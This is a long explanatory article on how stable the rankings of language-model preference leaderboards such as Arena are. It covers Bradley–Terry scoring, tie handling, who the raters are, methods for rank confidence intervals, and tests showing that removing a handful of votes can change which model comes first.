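# How stable are language-model rankings when the people rating them change?

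## How rater votes become a model's rank

Preference leaderboards are public tables that rank large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using people's votes on which of two answers they like better. They exist because tests with an answer key work well for arithmetic or multiple choice but are little use for judging a poem or a travel plan, where several answers may be acceptable and readers disagree about the best one. The best-known is Arena, which university researchers opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and which is now a company. On 22 November 2026, its main text board listed 427 models, based on 9,241,799 votes.

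A model's rank depends on who voted, so the same model might rank differently with other voters. How large this effect could be depends partly on how voters differ and partly on how ranks are calculated from their votes.

### From one vote to a score

A visitor to Arena types their own request and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, the site reveals the models' names, and it draws new models for the next request (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*). The platform's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), also describes buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues chose paired comparison over marks out of ten because a large crowd of strangers will not share a grading standard.

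The obvious way to turn these votes into a ranking is to compute how often each model wins. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of the site, point out the flaw: a raw win rate takes no account of the opponents, so a model that happened to meet weak ones looks strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each language model i a single score θᵢ and ties the scores to the votes by

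P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Two models with equal scores each win half the votes when compared with each other. A model that leads by 1 point wins 73% of them. Only differences between scores matter, so the analyst can set any model's score to zero and measure the others relative to it.

Maximum likelihood estimation sets the scores θ to the values that make the recorded votes most probable. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times model i beat model j, these values maximise the sum of wᵢⱼ · log P(i beats j) over all ordered pairs. At the maximum, each model's expected number of wins across all its opponents equals its actual number of wins.

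The formula doesn't account for ties. A common fix is to count a tie as half a win for each side, which is the default in Evalica, an open-source ranking package. So if 45 people prefer model A, 35 prefer model B and 20 call it even, the record becomes 55 to 45. This is crude because, as Arena notes, a tie can mean two good answers or two bad ones. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) argues more generally that a method built for clear wins and losses leaves out a notable portion of human judgements.

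The way a leaderboard handles ties can change models' ranks, even when the same votes are cast. Arena offers a version of its text leaderboard that excludes ties, which leaves the leading models with about a quarter fewer votes. A tie counts as half a win for each model, so excluding ties moves each pair's result further from an even split. On a November 2026 board, this raises the top score from 1526 to 1550 and puts an Anthropic model in ninth place instead of a Google one.

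### A worked example

This example uses three models, A, B and C, with 100 invented votes on each pair and ties already split. The table gives two possible sets of results and the scores each produces.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55–45 | 75–25 |
| A against C | 75–25 | 75–25 |
| B against C | 75–25 | 55–45 |
| Score of A | 1203.7 | 1203.7 |
| Score of B | 1178.4 | 1025.3 |
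| Score of C | 1000.0 | 1000.0 |
| Order | A, B, C | A, B, C |

In the first set, with C fixed at zero, the best-fitting values are 1.173 for A and 1.027 for B. With these values, A should win 53.6% of its votes against B and 76.4% against C, for a total of 130 wins, which matches its actual total of 55 + 75 = 130. The fitted 53.6% is a little below the 55% in the data because A and B did equally well against C. That is evidence that they are equally good, and the fit balances it against the votes between them.

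The four-digit scores use the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* gives the conversion as multiplying θ by 400/ln(10), about 173.7, and adding a constant, here 1000. A 400-point lead then means ten-to-one odds of winning. Arena describes its conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1000, which is equivalent if the coefficients are in base-10 logarithms. The conversion doesn't change any prediction or rank, and Arena calls it "purely cosmetic".

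The last step, converting scores to ranks, discards the size of the gaps between models. Chiang and colleagues define a model's rank as one plus the number of models with a higher score. Both columns of the table therefore give the order A, B, C, though B is 25 points behind A in one and 178 points behind in the other.

The gaps between ranks are just as uneven on real boards. On Arena's text board of 22 November, seven points separated Gemini 4 Carbon in first place from Gemini 4 Argon in second. On the chess scale, that gap corresponds to an expected vote split of about 51 to 49. Further down, only three points separated sixth place from tenth, so a drop smaller than the gap between first and second could move a model down four places.

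### What Arena corrects for

Arena's early leaderboards used standard Elo ratings, and it switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). The Michigan researchers compared several ranking systems and preferred Glicko, which is used in e-sports. In their tests, Bradley–Terry was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons, and a new model with few comparisons could look stronger than it was.

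Models on Arena receive unequal numbers of votes. Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model goes on the leaderboard and lets the site show new and leading models more often than others. To compensate, the site gives less weight to battles between models that meet often, and Arena states that this keeps its scores unbiased however it chooses the pairings.

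LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, added terms to the regression for an answer's length, headers, bold text and lists, so that a model would not gain merely from writing long, well-formatted replies. In March 2026 Arena began turning one in ten ordinary chat sessions into blind battles, and in May it began counting the votes from them. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one the user had been talking to, so Arena added a term for each bias.

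All of these adjustments concern the pairings, the answers or the page layout, and none concerns who is voting. The site can balance how often two models are paired without balancing, say, the numbers of programmers and schoolteachers who vote.

### Three things people mean by "stable"

Calling a ranking stable can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

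One claim is that the ranking would stay much the same with another sample of votes from the same sort of people. Votes depend partly on chance, including who logged on that day, what they asked, and which pair of models they drew. Singh and colleagues measured this in March 2025 by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. The uncertainty on each score was around 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap was unsurprising, but a reader who saw only the ranks would have thought one copy was well ahead of the other. Statisticians estimate this variation with confidence intervals, for instance by redrawing the votes at random many times (the bootstrap).

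A different claim is that the ranking would survive a change in the mix of voters. In the first set of votes, programmers might have cast half of the 100 votes on A and B, preferring A by 35 to 15, while everyone else preferred B by 30 to 20. That gives the 55–45 in the table. If programmers instead cast 30% of the votes and each group's preferences stay the same, A's share becomes 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49%. B then takes first place if the two groups agree about C. This reversal comes entirely from the new mix of voters, not from chance.

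Or the claim may be that the ranking does not depend on a few votes. In the first set, deleting eleven of A's 45 outright wins over B, out of 300 total votes, leaves B ahead by 45 to 44 and puts it first. In the second set, A would keep its place after the same deletion. This matters most when there is reason to doubt particular votes. Chiang and colleagues found users who had typed "hi" a hundred times or entered garbled text, and since September 2025 Arena has removed votes from people whose voting pattern is statistically anomalous.

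A lead can be safe from one of these three risks but not another. With a hundred times as many votes in the same proportions, A's lead in the first set would be safe from bad luck and from the loss of eleven votes, but a change in the share of programmers would threaten it just as much as before.

### Whose preferences the board measures

The *rater pool* is the people whose judgements produced a ranking. The *target population* is the people whose judgements the ranking is meant to represent, such as all adults in a country or the employees who will use a chatbot their company is about to buy. A pollster starts from the target population and recruits respondents from it. If the sample is unbalanced, the pollster can compare it with census figures and weight the groups to match (post-stratification).

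A public voting site instead takes whoever turns up. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and acknowledged that this could bias the results. Of the conversations they had collected by January 2024, 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese. The audience has since grown, and when the site took its present name, Arena, in 2026, it reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. But these are still people who chose to come, and the number of countries doesn't show how many voters are old or young, or use a chatbot for work.

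Arena's *FAQ* invites visitors to submit as many votes as they like, so someone who votes every evening has far more influence on the rankings than someone who tries the site once.

In Arena's founding paper, Chiang and colleagues define a model's true score using a probability distribution over pairs of models and human responses. They specify that every pair should count equally, but not whom the human responses should represent, so the responses are those of whoever was on the site. The scores are well-defined estimates of what Arena's voters prefer, but no one can check them against a broader population because the paper doesn't specify one.

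One can coherently treat Arena's voters as the target population, which removes the problem of bias by definition. But a buyer choosing a model for a hospital or a school then learns only what visitors to a website liked. The population also keeps changing. Since May 2026 it has included people who came to the site to chat and were put into a blind comparison, so a model's scores from 2024 and today reflect the preferences of different groups of people.

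### Why more votes do not help

The same FAQ tells visitors that the more they vote, "the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes". The first adjective is fair. If 55 of 100 independent voters prefer A, the 95% margin of error on that share is about 10 percentage points either way. With 10,000 voters it is about 1 point. The pattern shows on a real board, where in November 2026 Arena gave a Google model with 4,273 votes an uncertainty of ±10 points and an Anthropic model with 84,375 votes ±3. (Repeat votes from one person add less information than votes from new people, so the gain is smaller than the raw count suggests.)

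"Representative" is another matter. Suppose the target population is three-tenths programmers while the pool is half programmers, as in the example. The error that comes from the mix is the sum, over the groups, of

(group's share of the pool − group's share of the target) × group's preference for A

For programmers this is (0.5 − 0.3) × 70% = 14 points, and for everyone else it is (0.5 − 0.7) × 40% = −8 points. The total is 6 points in A's favour, which is the difference between the 55% measured in the pool and the true figure of 49% for the target. Collecting more votes does not reduce this error. With 100 votes the pool's estimate is 55% give or take 10 points, which includes the true figure, but with 10,000 votes the margin shrinks to 1 point and the true figure is well outside that range.

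Extra votes reduce this error only if they come from the people who were missing, so votes from a model trained on the existing voters' choices don't reduce it. Arena now uses a model trained on millions of earlier human votes to give some new models a provisional score, labelled AutoEval, before enough people have judged them. Arena reports that the resulting rankings correlate with its live ones at above 0.98. This is good evidence that the model has learned what Arena's voters like, but it isn't evidence of what other people like.

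## What theory and simulation say about confidence intervals on ranks

A rank interval is the range of ranks compatible with the votes at a stated confidence level, usually 95%. It shows how much a model's rank could have varied with a different sample of votes from the same mix of raters, but not how it would change with a different mix. Even when the mix stays the same, the most common method is unreliable for models that are tied or nearly tied, which is when readers most need an interval.

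### Redrawing the votes

The common method is the bootstrap, which uses the recorded votes as a stand-in for all the votes that could have come in. For ranks it has four steps:

1. Draw votes at random from the record, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the old one. Some votes will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to the new set.
3. Rank the models by their new scores.
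4. Repeat this a thousand times or more and sort the ranks that each model received. For a 95% interval, cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

In the first set of votes in the worked example, A beat B by 55 to 45 and both beat C by 75 to 25. If every vote was a clear win, B finishes ahead of A in about 20% of the redrawings, and C comes last in nearly all of them. The intervals are therefore 1–2 for A and B, and 3 for C. In the second set, A beat both B and C by 75 to 25 and B beat C by 55 to 45, so the intervals are 1 for A, and 2–3 for B and C. Both sets gave the order A, B, C, but chance could easily swap A and B in the first set, and B and C in the second.

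In Arena's founding paper, Chiang and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for each model's score. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. If the intervals all contain the true scores, this interval-overlap rule never gives a model a worse rank than its true one, but it may give a better one. Counting the models whose whole interval lies below gives the opposite guarantee, that no model gets a better rank than its true one.

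By mid-2026 Arena was reporting a "rank spread" that gave each model a best and a worst rank. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, list these spreads for 45 models, using a public release of about 140,000 Arena votes. Every spread in their table matches the overlap rule applied in both directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash came eighth, with a score interval of 1057.9 to 1069.7. Three models had intervals wholly above that range and 37 had intervals wholly below it, so its spread is 4 to 8. The one-sided rule would have given only the 4, with six models tied for second just ahead of it.

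The overlap rule depends on sound score intervals, and Chiang and colleagues tested theirs in two ways. First, they simulated votes from invented true scores, and the intervals contained those scores at close to the intended rate however many models there were. Second, they replayed 213,576 real votes to compare the bootstrap with "sandwich" standard errors, a formula that stays valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe the votes exactly. The two methods were often indistinguishable, but the sandwich intervals were wider but steadier in small samples and slightly narrower in large ones, so the site adopted them. Both tests were of intervals on scores, and an interval on a rank can fail even when the interval on the underlying score is sound.

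### Why ties break the bootstrap

The bootstrap works when results from resampled data vary around the recorded result in the same way that recorded results vary around the truth. This is a good approximation for scores, because a small change in the votes changes a score by a small, proportionate amount. A rank, however, stays the same until two scores cross, then changes by a whole place. When two models have equal true scores, tiny chance differences in the votes decide their order. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason that the usual mathematical justification for the bootstrap doesn't apply to ranks.

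Suppose ten models are equally good, and one happens to score 1.5 standard errors above its true value. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score.) In a fresh sample of votes, this model would come last one time in ten, like any other. But every bootstrap redrawing starts from the recorded votes, in which the model is already ahead, and adds new chance errors to the original one. On average, the model comes last in only about 0.2% of the redrawings. The 95% interval therefore excludes last place, even though the model is no better than the other nine.

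Collecting more votes doesn't fix this, because it shrinks the chance gaps between the models and the spread across resamples at the same rate. The model that leads by chance therefore stays 1.5 standard errors ahead.

Neuhof and Benjamini measured the damage in a simulation with 10 or 30 models, each scored on 10 or 200 items. They made some models exactly equal in some runs and asked for 90%, 95% or 98% confidence. Averaged over all the settings, the intervals contained the truth this often:

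| Method | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 66% | 98% |
| Holm-corrected pairwise tests | 98% | 99.9% |

The failure was worse with more models. In the runs with a 95% target and no correlation between models, the bootstrap's coverage with ties was 71% to 77% for 10 models and about 57% for 30. With 30 models, increasing the number of items from 10 to 200 made almost no difference to coverage.

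Part of the shortfall comes from Neuhof and Benjamini's strict standard. If three models tie for first place, each could hold rank 1, 2 or 3, and an interval counts as correct only if it contains all three ranks. The bootstrap's intervals would be correct more often if they had to contain only one of them. Real models rarely tie exactly, but nearly tied models raise much the same problem, since the weakest of them may score well by chance. The simulated data were scores on a shared set of items rather than votes on pairs, so the percentages may not carry over to a voting site, although the mechanism does.

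### Testing pairs and counting the results

The Holm-based method leaves ranks out of the calculation until the last step. It tests the differences between scores, which do change smoothly with the votes, and then counts how many of them are significant. On a board with M models, the 95% interval for one model comes from these steps:

1. For each of the M − 1 rivals, calculate a p-value for the claim that the rival is better. This is the probability of seeing a lead at least as large as the rival's if the two were really equal.
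2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Compare the smallest with 0.025/(M − 1), the next with 0.025/(M − 2), and so on. Stop at the first one that is too large. The rivals before that point count as significantly better.
3. The best plausible rank is one plus the number of significantly better rivals.
4. Repeat the tests for the claim that each rival is worse. The worst plausible rank is M minus the number of significantly worse rivals.

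If a model has five rivals, the p-values for each rival being better than it might be 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.02 and 0.3. The corrected thresholds are 0.005, 0.00625, 0.0083, 0.0125 and 0.025. The first three rivals pass and the fourth fails, so the model's best plausible rank is 4. Without the correction, the fourth rival would also have passed, and the best plausible rank would have been 5.

The correction matters because a large leaderboard involves many comparisons. If a model is really tied with 44 others, testing each at 2.5% produces about one false "better" and one false "worse" on average. Holm's sliding thresholds limit the probability of any such mistake to 2.5% on each side. If there is no mistake, no tied model counts as above or below the model being ranked, and the interval contains every rank that model could hold. Sture Holm of Uppsala University set out the proof in 2013.

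Holm intervals are wider than bootstrap intervals. In one of the noisiest settings without ties, with 30 models and 10 items, the 95% Holm intervals spanned half of the leaderboard on average, and the bootstrap intervals spanned a fifth. With 200 items, these widths fell to 9% and 5%. The Holm intervals in these runs contained the true ranks almost every time, more often than the required 95%, so they were wider than necessary. Neuhof and Benjamini acknowledge this and note that methods that account for correlations between models can give narrower intervals but need more computation.

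On Arena's own votes, the Holm intervals were only slightly wider overall than Arena's spreads. They were the same for 23 of the 45 models, wider for 21 and narrower for one. The biggest changes were about three ranks. For example, Gemma 3 27B went from 14–24 to 11–24.

*Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Gao, Shen and Zhang, 2022) reaches a similar result by adapting the overlap rule. Its method gives a rank interval for one model, chosen before looking at the results. That model's score gets an ordinary 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors either side. Each rival's score gets a wider interval of slightly more than √(2 ln n) standard errors either side, where n is the number of models. If n₁ rivals' intervals lie wholly above the chosen model's interval and n₂ lie wholly below it, the chosen model's rank interval runs from n₁ + 1 to n − n₂.

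The rivals need the extra width because there are so many of them. The chosen model's interval can miss 5% of the time, but if each rival's could too, a large board would nearly always have some that did. The standard error itself is 1/ρ, where ρ² is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the model's votes and p is its chance of winning each one. A vote between evenly matched models therefore adds 0.25 to ρ², and a vote in a 90–10 mismatch adds only 0.09. (The formula printed for the chosen model's interval multiplies by ρ, but the paper's own theorem implies dividing by it.)

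The rules differ in how large a gap between two models' scores they require before placing one model above the other. The table gives that gap in standard errors of a single score, assuming the two models have equal and independent errors. It uses the 45 models in Neuhof and Benjamini's comparison and the 427 on Arena's board in November 2026.

| Rule | 45 models | 427 models |
|---|---|---|
| One test of the difference, at 5% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
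| Arena's overlap rule, with 95% intervals | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Holm, smallest p-value | 4.6 | 5.4 |

The overlap rule is stricter than a single test, which explains why it does fairly well on 45 models, but it doesn't become stricter as the leaderboard grows. Arena's most heavily tested models each have a score uncertainty of ±3 points. The overlap rule separates two such models when their scores differ by 6 points, while the first step of Holm's method requires a gap of about 8 points when there are 427 models.

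### Drawing fewer items

Xu and colleagues keep the bootstrap but draw smaller samples. They work with benchmarks that score each model on N tasks, and each sample contains only m of those tasks, where m is smaller than N. They re-rank the models on each sample, record how often each model lands at each rank, and cut off the tails as before. By default, m is N^0.9 rounded down, which is 268 for 500 tasks.

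Drawing fewer than N tasks helps because it stops chance gaps in the recorded scores from fixing the order of equally good models. Those gaps are of the order of 1/√N, and redrawing m tasks adds noise of the order of 1/√m. In the ordinary bootstrap m equals N, so the noise is about the same size as the gaps, and a model that was ahead by chance tends to stay ahead. If m is much smaller than N, the noise is much larger than the gaps, and the tied models change places freely, as they would in a fresh sample. Real differences don't shrink as N grows, so they remain visible provided m is still large.

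Xu and colleagues prove that this works in the limit, as N and m both grow and m/N shrinks to zero. At ordinary sizes, it only partly fixes the problem. With 500 tasks and m = 268, the luck in the original sample is still 73% as large as the new noise from redrawing. In the example of ten equal models, the lucky one should come last in 10% of the redrawings. With m = 268 it does so in about 0.8%, up from 0.2%, and with m = 41, which is N to the power 0.6, in about 4.5%.

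A smaller m also makes real differences harder to detect. In one simulation by Xu and colleagues, two models had true success rates of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks, a gap so large that the better one would almost never lose. It came first in 97% of the redrawings with the default m, but in only 81% with m = 41. When the rates were 50% and 50.5%, the worse model won 43% of the time, and the default gave the better one 54% of first places, which is about right. Xu and colleagues know of no general rule for choosing m that comes with a guarantee. They recommend the default because, in further simulations, it was within 8% of the most accurate choice unless all the models were tied.

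Those simulations and a test on held-out tasks measured how well the method corrects inflated scores. They didn't measure how often the rank intervals contain the true rank, which Neuhof and Benjamini checked for theirs. The intervals also mean something slightly different, because they estimate where a model would rank if someone drew another benchmark of the same size. By default they cover 80% of those outcomes. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with 173 entries, the two joint leaders each had an interval of 1–6, and the third-place entry had 1–7.

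For a leaderboard with many close models, the pairwise tests are therefore the safer choice at present. Their guarantee holds even with ties, and they met it in a simulation. The smaller bootstrap gives more information about how often each order would occur, and could become more reliable on very large sets of votes, but ties are still a problem for its default intervals.

### One model or the whole board

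A 95% confidence interval on a rank can have marginal or simultaneous coverage. Marginal coverage means that the interval for any one model, chosen in advance, contains that model's true rank at least 95% of the time. Simultaneous coverage means that, at least 95% of the time, every interval on the leaderboard contains its model's true rank.

The difference grows with the number of models on the leaderboard. With marginal 95% intervals on 427 models, about 21 intervals could be wrong. Even with 45 models, if the errors were independent and each interval was right exactly 95% of the time, all 45 would be right at once only about 10% of the time.

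Marginal coverage is enough for a company that wants to know where its own model stands, but not for someone who looks up whichever model came first, because the winner is more likely than other models to have been lucky. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that their marginal intervals don't support choosing a model after seeing the ranking. The interval of Gao and colleagues has the same limit, since the model has to be chosen beforehand.

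Chiang and colleagues' guarantee for the overlap rule requires simultaneous intervals, because each model's rank depends on every model's score. They give a correction that widens the intervals, and their paper shows results with and without it because the corrected results are more conservative. In their replay of real votes, the corrected intervals contained all the reference scores every time. The intervals in Neuhof and Benjamini's table, which reproduce Arena's spreads, are computed separately for each score, so the guarantee doesn't cover those spreads.

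Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models*, go further and apply the confidence level to the complete order. Their method produces a set of possible orderings that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability, and draws the set as a single diagram. Arrows connect models whose order is settled, and models without a path between them could be in either order. For the first set of votes in the worked example, the diagram would have arrows from A to C and from B to C but none between A and B, representing the two orderings A, B, C and B, A, C. Separate intervals would give both A and B the range 1–2 without showing that they can't both be second.

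### Redrawing people instead of votes

All of these methods require an estimate of how much the votes would vary by chance, and the usual calculations treat each vote as independent. Repeat votes from one person violate that assumption, because someone who prefers short answers in one vote will probably prefer them in the next.

The remedy is to resample people rather than individual votes. The analyst lists everyone who voted, draws the same number of people with replacement, and takes all the votes of each person drawn. The rest of the bootstrap is unchanged.

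Suppose 100 people each compare models A and B ten times, and A wins 550 of the 1,000 votes. The table shows the 95% margin of error on A's 55% share and how often B comes out ahead, under three assumptions about the people.

| How the 100 people vote | Margin, redrawing votes | Margin, redrawing people | B ahead, redrawing votes | B ahead, redrawing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 55% of the time | ±3.1 points | ±3.1 points | 0.1% | 0.1% |
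| Half pick A 80% of the time, half 30% | ±3.1 points | ±5.6 points | 0.1% | 4% |
| 55 always pick A, 45 always pick B | ±3.1 points | ±9.8 points | 0.1% | 16% |

Redrawing votes ignores who cast them, so A's 95% rank interval is 1 in every row. Redrawing people widens the interval to 1–2 in the lower two rows, because B is ahead in more than 2.5% of the redrawings. If people's tastes differ, the 1,000 votes contain much less information about which model the next group of people would prefer.

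When each person casts k votes, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r, where r is the correlation between two votes by the same person. In the middle row, r is about 0.25 and the variance grows by a factor of 3.3, so the margin grows by a factor of √3.3, or about 1.8.

How much the margin of error grows depends on how unevenly people vote, as well as on the average number of votes per person. The data in Arena's founding paper contained 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of 2.7 each. With r at 0.25 and everyone voting about equally often, the margin of error would grow by 19%. If nine users in ten had voted once and the rest 18 times, for the same average, the margin of error would nearly double. The correlation on Arena is probably below 0.25, because successive votes by one person usually concern different pairs of models. Measuring it requires knowing which votes came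 from the same person.

Grouping doesn't always change the result much. Xu and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench Verified, where many tasks come from the same code repositories and may be similar. Their correction to the top score was 1.12 percentage points when they redrew tasks one by one and 1.16 when they redrew tasks from the same repository as a group. They found that other benchmarks could be more sensitive to grouping.

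Redrawing people doesn't correct for an unrepresentative pool, any more than extra votes do.

### When earlier votes decide the next pair

Independence fails in another way if a site uses its results so far to choose which models to compare next. Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favours the pairs for which one more vote would narrow the confidence interval most. For a pair with n votes, the chance of selection is proportional to

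s/√n − s/√(n + 1)

where s measures how variable the pair's results have been. With equal s, a pair with 25 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as one with 100. Since s depends on how people voted earlier, a different result this morning would lead to different comparisons this afternoon.

Valid intervals are still possible. Weighting each vote by one over its pair's chance of selection corrects for uneven pairings and keeps the estimated win rates unbiased. Chiang and colleagues' intervals also require every pair's chance of selection to stay above a fixed minimum and to stabilize as votes accumulate. A site that keeps adding new models and shows them more often may never fully meet the last condition.

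An ordinary bootstrap resamples the votes the site collected but doesn't repeat the process of choosing which models to compare, so it misses any uncertainty from that process. Gao and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes that models are paired purely at random. The pairwise tests can still be used, but only if their p-values come from a method that accounts for how the pairs were chosen.

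Adaptive selection also helps less with ranking than with measuring individual match-ups. In Chiang and colleagues' simulation, estimating the win rates to a given precision took 4,400 votes with adaptive selection and 6,800 with random pairs. Estimating the Bradley–Terry scores, which determine the ranks, took 16,400 and 17,200 votes respectively.

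## How many votes decide the top of public leaderboards

The vote-dropping test searches for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes a ranking. Unlike a bootstrap, which redraws votes at random, it removes the votes that most support the current order, so it shows how much the ranking could change in the worst case if a few votes were missing. In one historical set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes changes which model comes first.

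### An idea from economics

In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) tested whether the findings of well-known economic studies depended on a handful of participants. One study was a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. Access to loans appeared to lower business profits by $4.55 a fortnight, with a standard error of $5.88, so the trial found no clear effect. Removing a single household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40. Removing 15 households changed it to a statistically significant gain of $7.03, with a standard error of $2.55.

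Trying every possible set of data points would take too long. With 400 data points, there are about a billion sets of four, and analyzing them at one second each would take more than 33 years. Broderick and colleagues instead estimate the effect of each data point separately, sort the estimates and add up the largest. They then rerun the actual analysis once without those points to check whether the conclusion changes.

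### How the test works on votes

Broderick later applied the method to leaderboards with Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. To test whether model i's lead over model j is secure, they take four steps:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
2. For each vote, including votes on other models, estimate how much it adds to the gap θᵢ − θⱼ.
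3. Remove the votes that add most, up to a chosen limit such as 1% of the total.
4. Fit the model again without them and check whether j is now ahead.

To test first place, the method compares the leader with its rivals, starting with the closest. To test the top five, it compares each model in the group with each model outside it. Analyzing a data set of about 50,000 votes takes less than three minutes on a laptop.

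The estimate in the second step is (y − p) × s. Here y is 1 if the first model in the pair won and 0 if it lost, and p is the probability of a win under the fitted scores, so y − p measures how surprising the result was. The factor s measures how strongly a vote on that pair affects the gap. In matrix form, s = (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀH⁻¹x, where x is 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for the rest, eᵢ and eⱼ pick out the two scores of interest, and H is the matrix of second derivatives from the fit. (Huang and colleagues print an extra factor of p(1 − p), which doesn't belong in the derivative.)

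The first set of votes in the worked example, where A led B by 0.146, shows what this gives.

| Result of the vote | Number of votes | Change in A's lead if one is removed |
|---|---|---|
| A beat B | 55 | −0.0135 |
| C beat B | 25 | −0.0104 |
| A beat C | 75 | −0.0036 |
| B beat C | 75 | +0.0037 |
| C beat A | 25 | +0.0116 |
| B beat A | 45 | +0.0157 |

The search therefore removes A's wins over B. Removing eleven of them shifts the gap by a total of 0.149, just more than A's lead, so B moves into first place. Removing one of C's wins over B (second row) helps B almost three times as much as removing one of A's routine wins over C, because C is the weakest model and its wins over B were upsets.

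### The counts

Huang and colleagues applied the test to several public sets of votes and to two sports, which also produce pairwise results. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, repeated it on seven of the nine data sets. They also counted how many votes would have to be switched from the winner to the loser. The table gives the number of changes each search needed to put a different competitor first.

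| Data set | Total results | Removed (Huang and colleagues) | Removed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | – | – |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
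| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | – | – |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| Men's tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Vision Arena, Search Arena and WebDev Arena are sister sites of Chatbot Arena for questions about images, web search and building web pages. MT-bench is a fixed set of questions with follow-ups, and its 58 human raters were mostly graduate students. In the rows marked "AI judge", a language model chose the winners.

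The smallest number of votes needed to change first place ranges from 0.003% of all votes on Chatbot Arena to 2.7% on MT-bench. On Chatbot Arena, changing first place took more votes than replacing a model in the top ten or top 20, which took only one. Replacing a model in the top five took three votes, and replacing one in the top three took 29.

These Chatbot Arena votes cover 64 models from the GPT-4 era, and the counts don't apply directly to the current leaderboard. If a model mostly faces opponents of similar strength, removing one surprising loss raises its score by roughly 700/n points on the chess rating scale, where n is its number of votes. With 20,000 votes, that is about 0.035 points. Removing about 200 such losses would then close a seven-point gap, like the one between the top two models in November 2026.

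### The two decisive votes

On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-1106-preview was narrowly ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same model. Removing two votes puts GPT-4-0125-preview in first place. In both votes, it had lost to a much weaker model.

In one comparison, a user asked how to write Python classes that people can install with pip, Python's standard package installer. GPT-4-0125-preview gave detailed instructions with code, but the user preferred a shorter answer from Vicuna-13b, ranked 22nd, that broke off mid-sentence. In the other, a student asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV. GPT-4-0125-preview suggested several, including a compiler and a memory allocator. The student preferred a list from StripedHyena-Nous-7b, ranked 45th, which proposed chatbots and phone apps and barely mentioned C++.

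Huang and colleagues used a later model, GPT-5.1, to compare the answers. It rated both pairs easy to tell apart and favoured GPT-4-0125-preview each time. In MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026), Broderick suggested that such voters may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention, though nobody can know.

The content of these two conversations does not affect their influence on the ranking, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only who beat whom. Every loss by GPT-4-0125-preview to Vicuna-13b has the same influence, and other pairs of votes could well have changed the order too. The search also tends to select upsets, because more surprising votes have more influence. Upsets are the votes most likely to look like mistakes, so finding apparent mistakes among the most influential votes is poor evidence that mistakes are common in the data.

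The treatment of ties mattered as much as these two votes. In an earlier version of the analysis that left ties out, GPT-4-0125-preview came first, and the search had to remove nine of 39,716 votes to put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead.

### Why the two searches disagree

Both teams used much the same method, but to change the order on Chatbot Arena, Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed 5 votes and Huang and colleagues removed 2. On WebDev Arena, they removed 179 and 18, respectively. All four counts can be correct because each is an upper bound on the true minimum. Refitting confirmed that removing each set of votes changes the order, but neither search tried every set, so a smaller one may exist. The lower counts are the better bounds, so the true minimum is one or two votes on Chatbot Arena and at most 18 on WebDev Arena.

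The results for reversed votes were a sign that 179 was far too high. Reversing a vote takes a win from one model and gives it to the other, so between evenly matched models it moves the gap about twice as far as removing the vote. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 15 times as many removals as reversals on WebDev Arena, compared with 1.5 to 2 times as many on the other six data sets.

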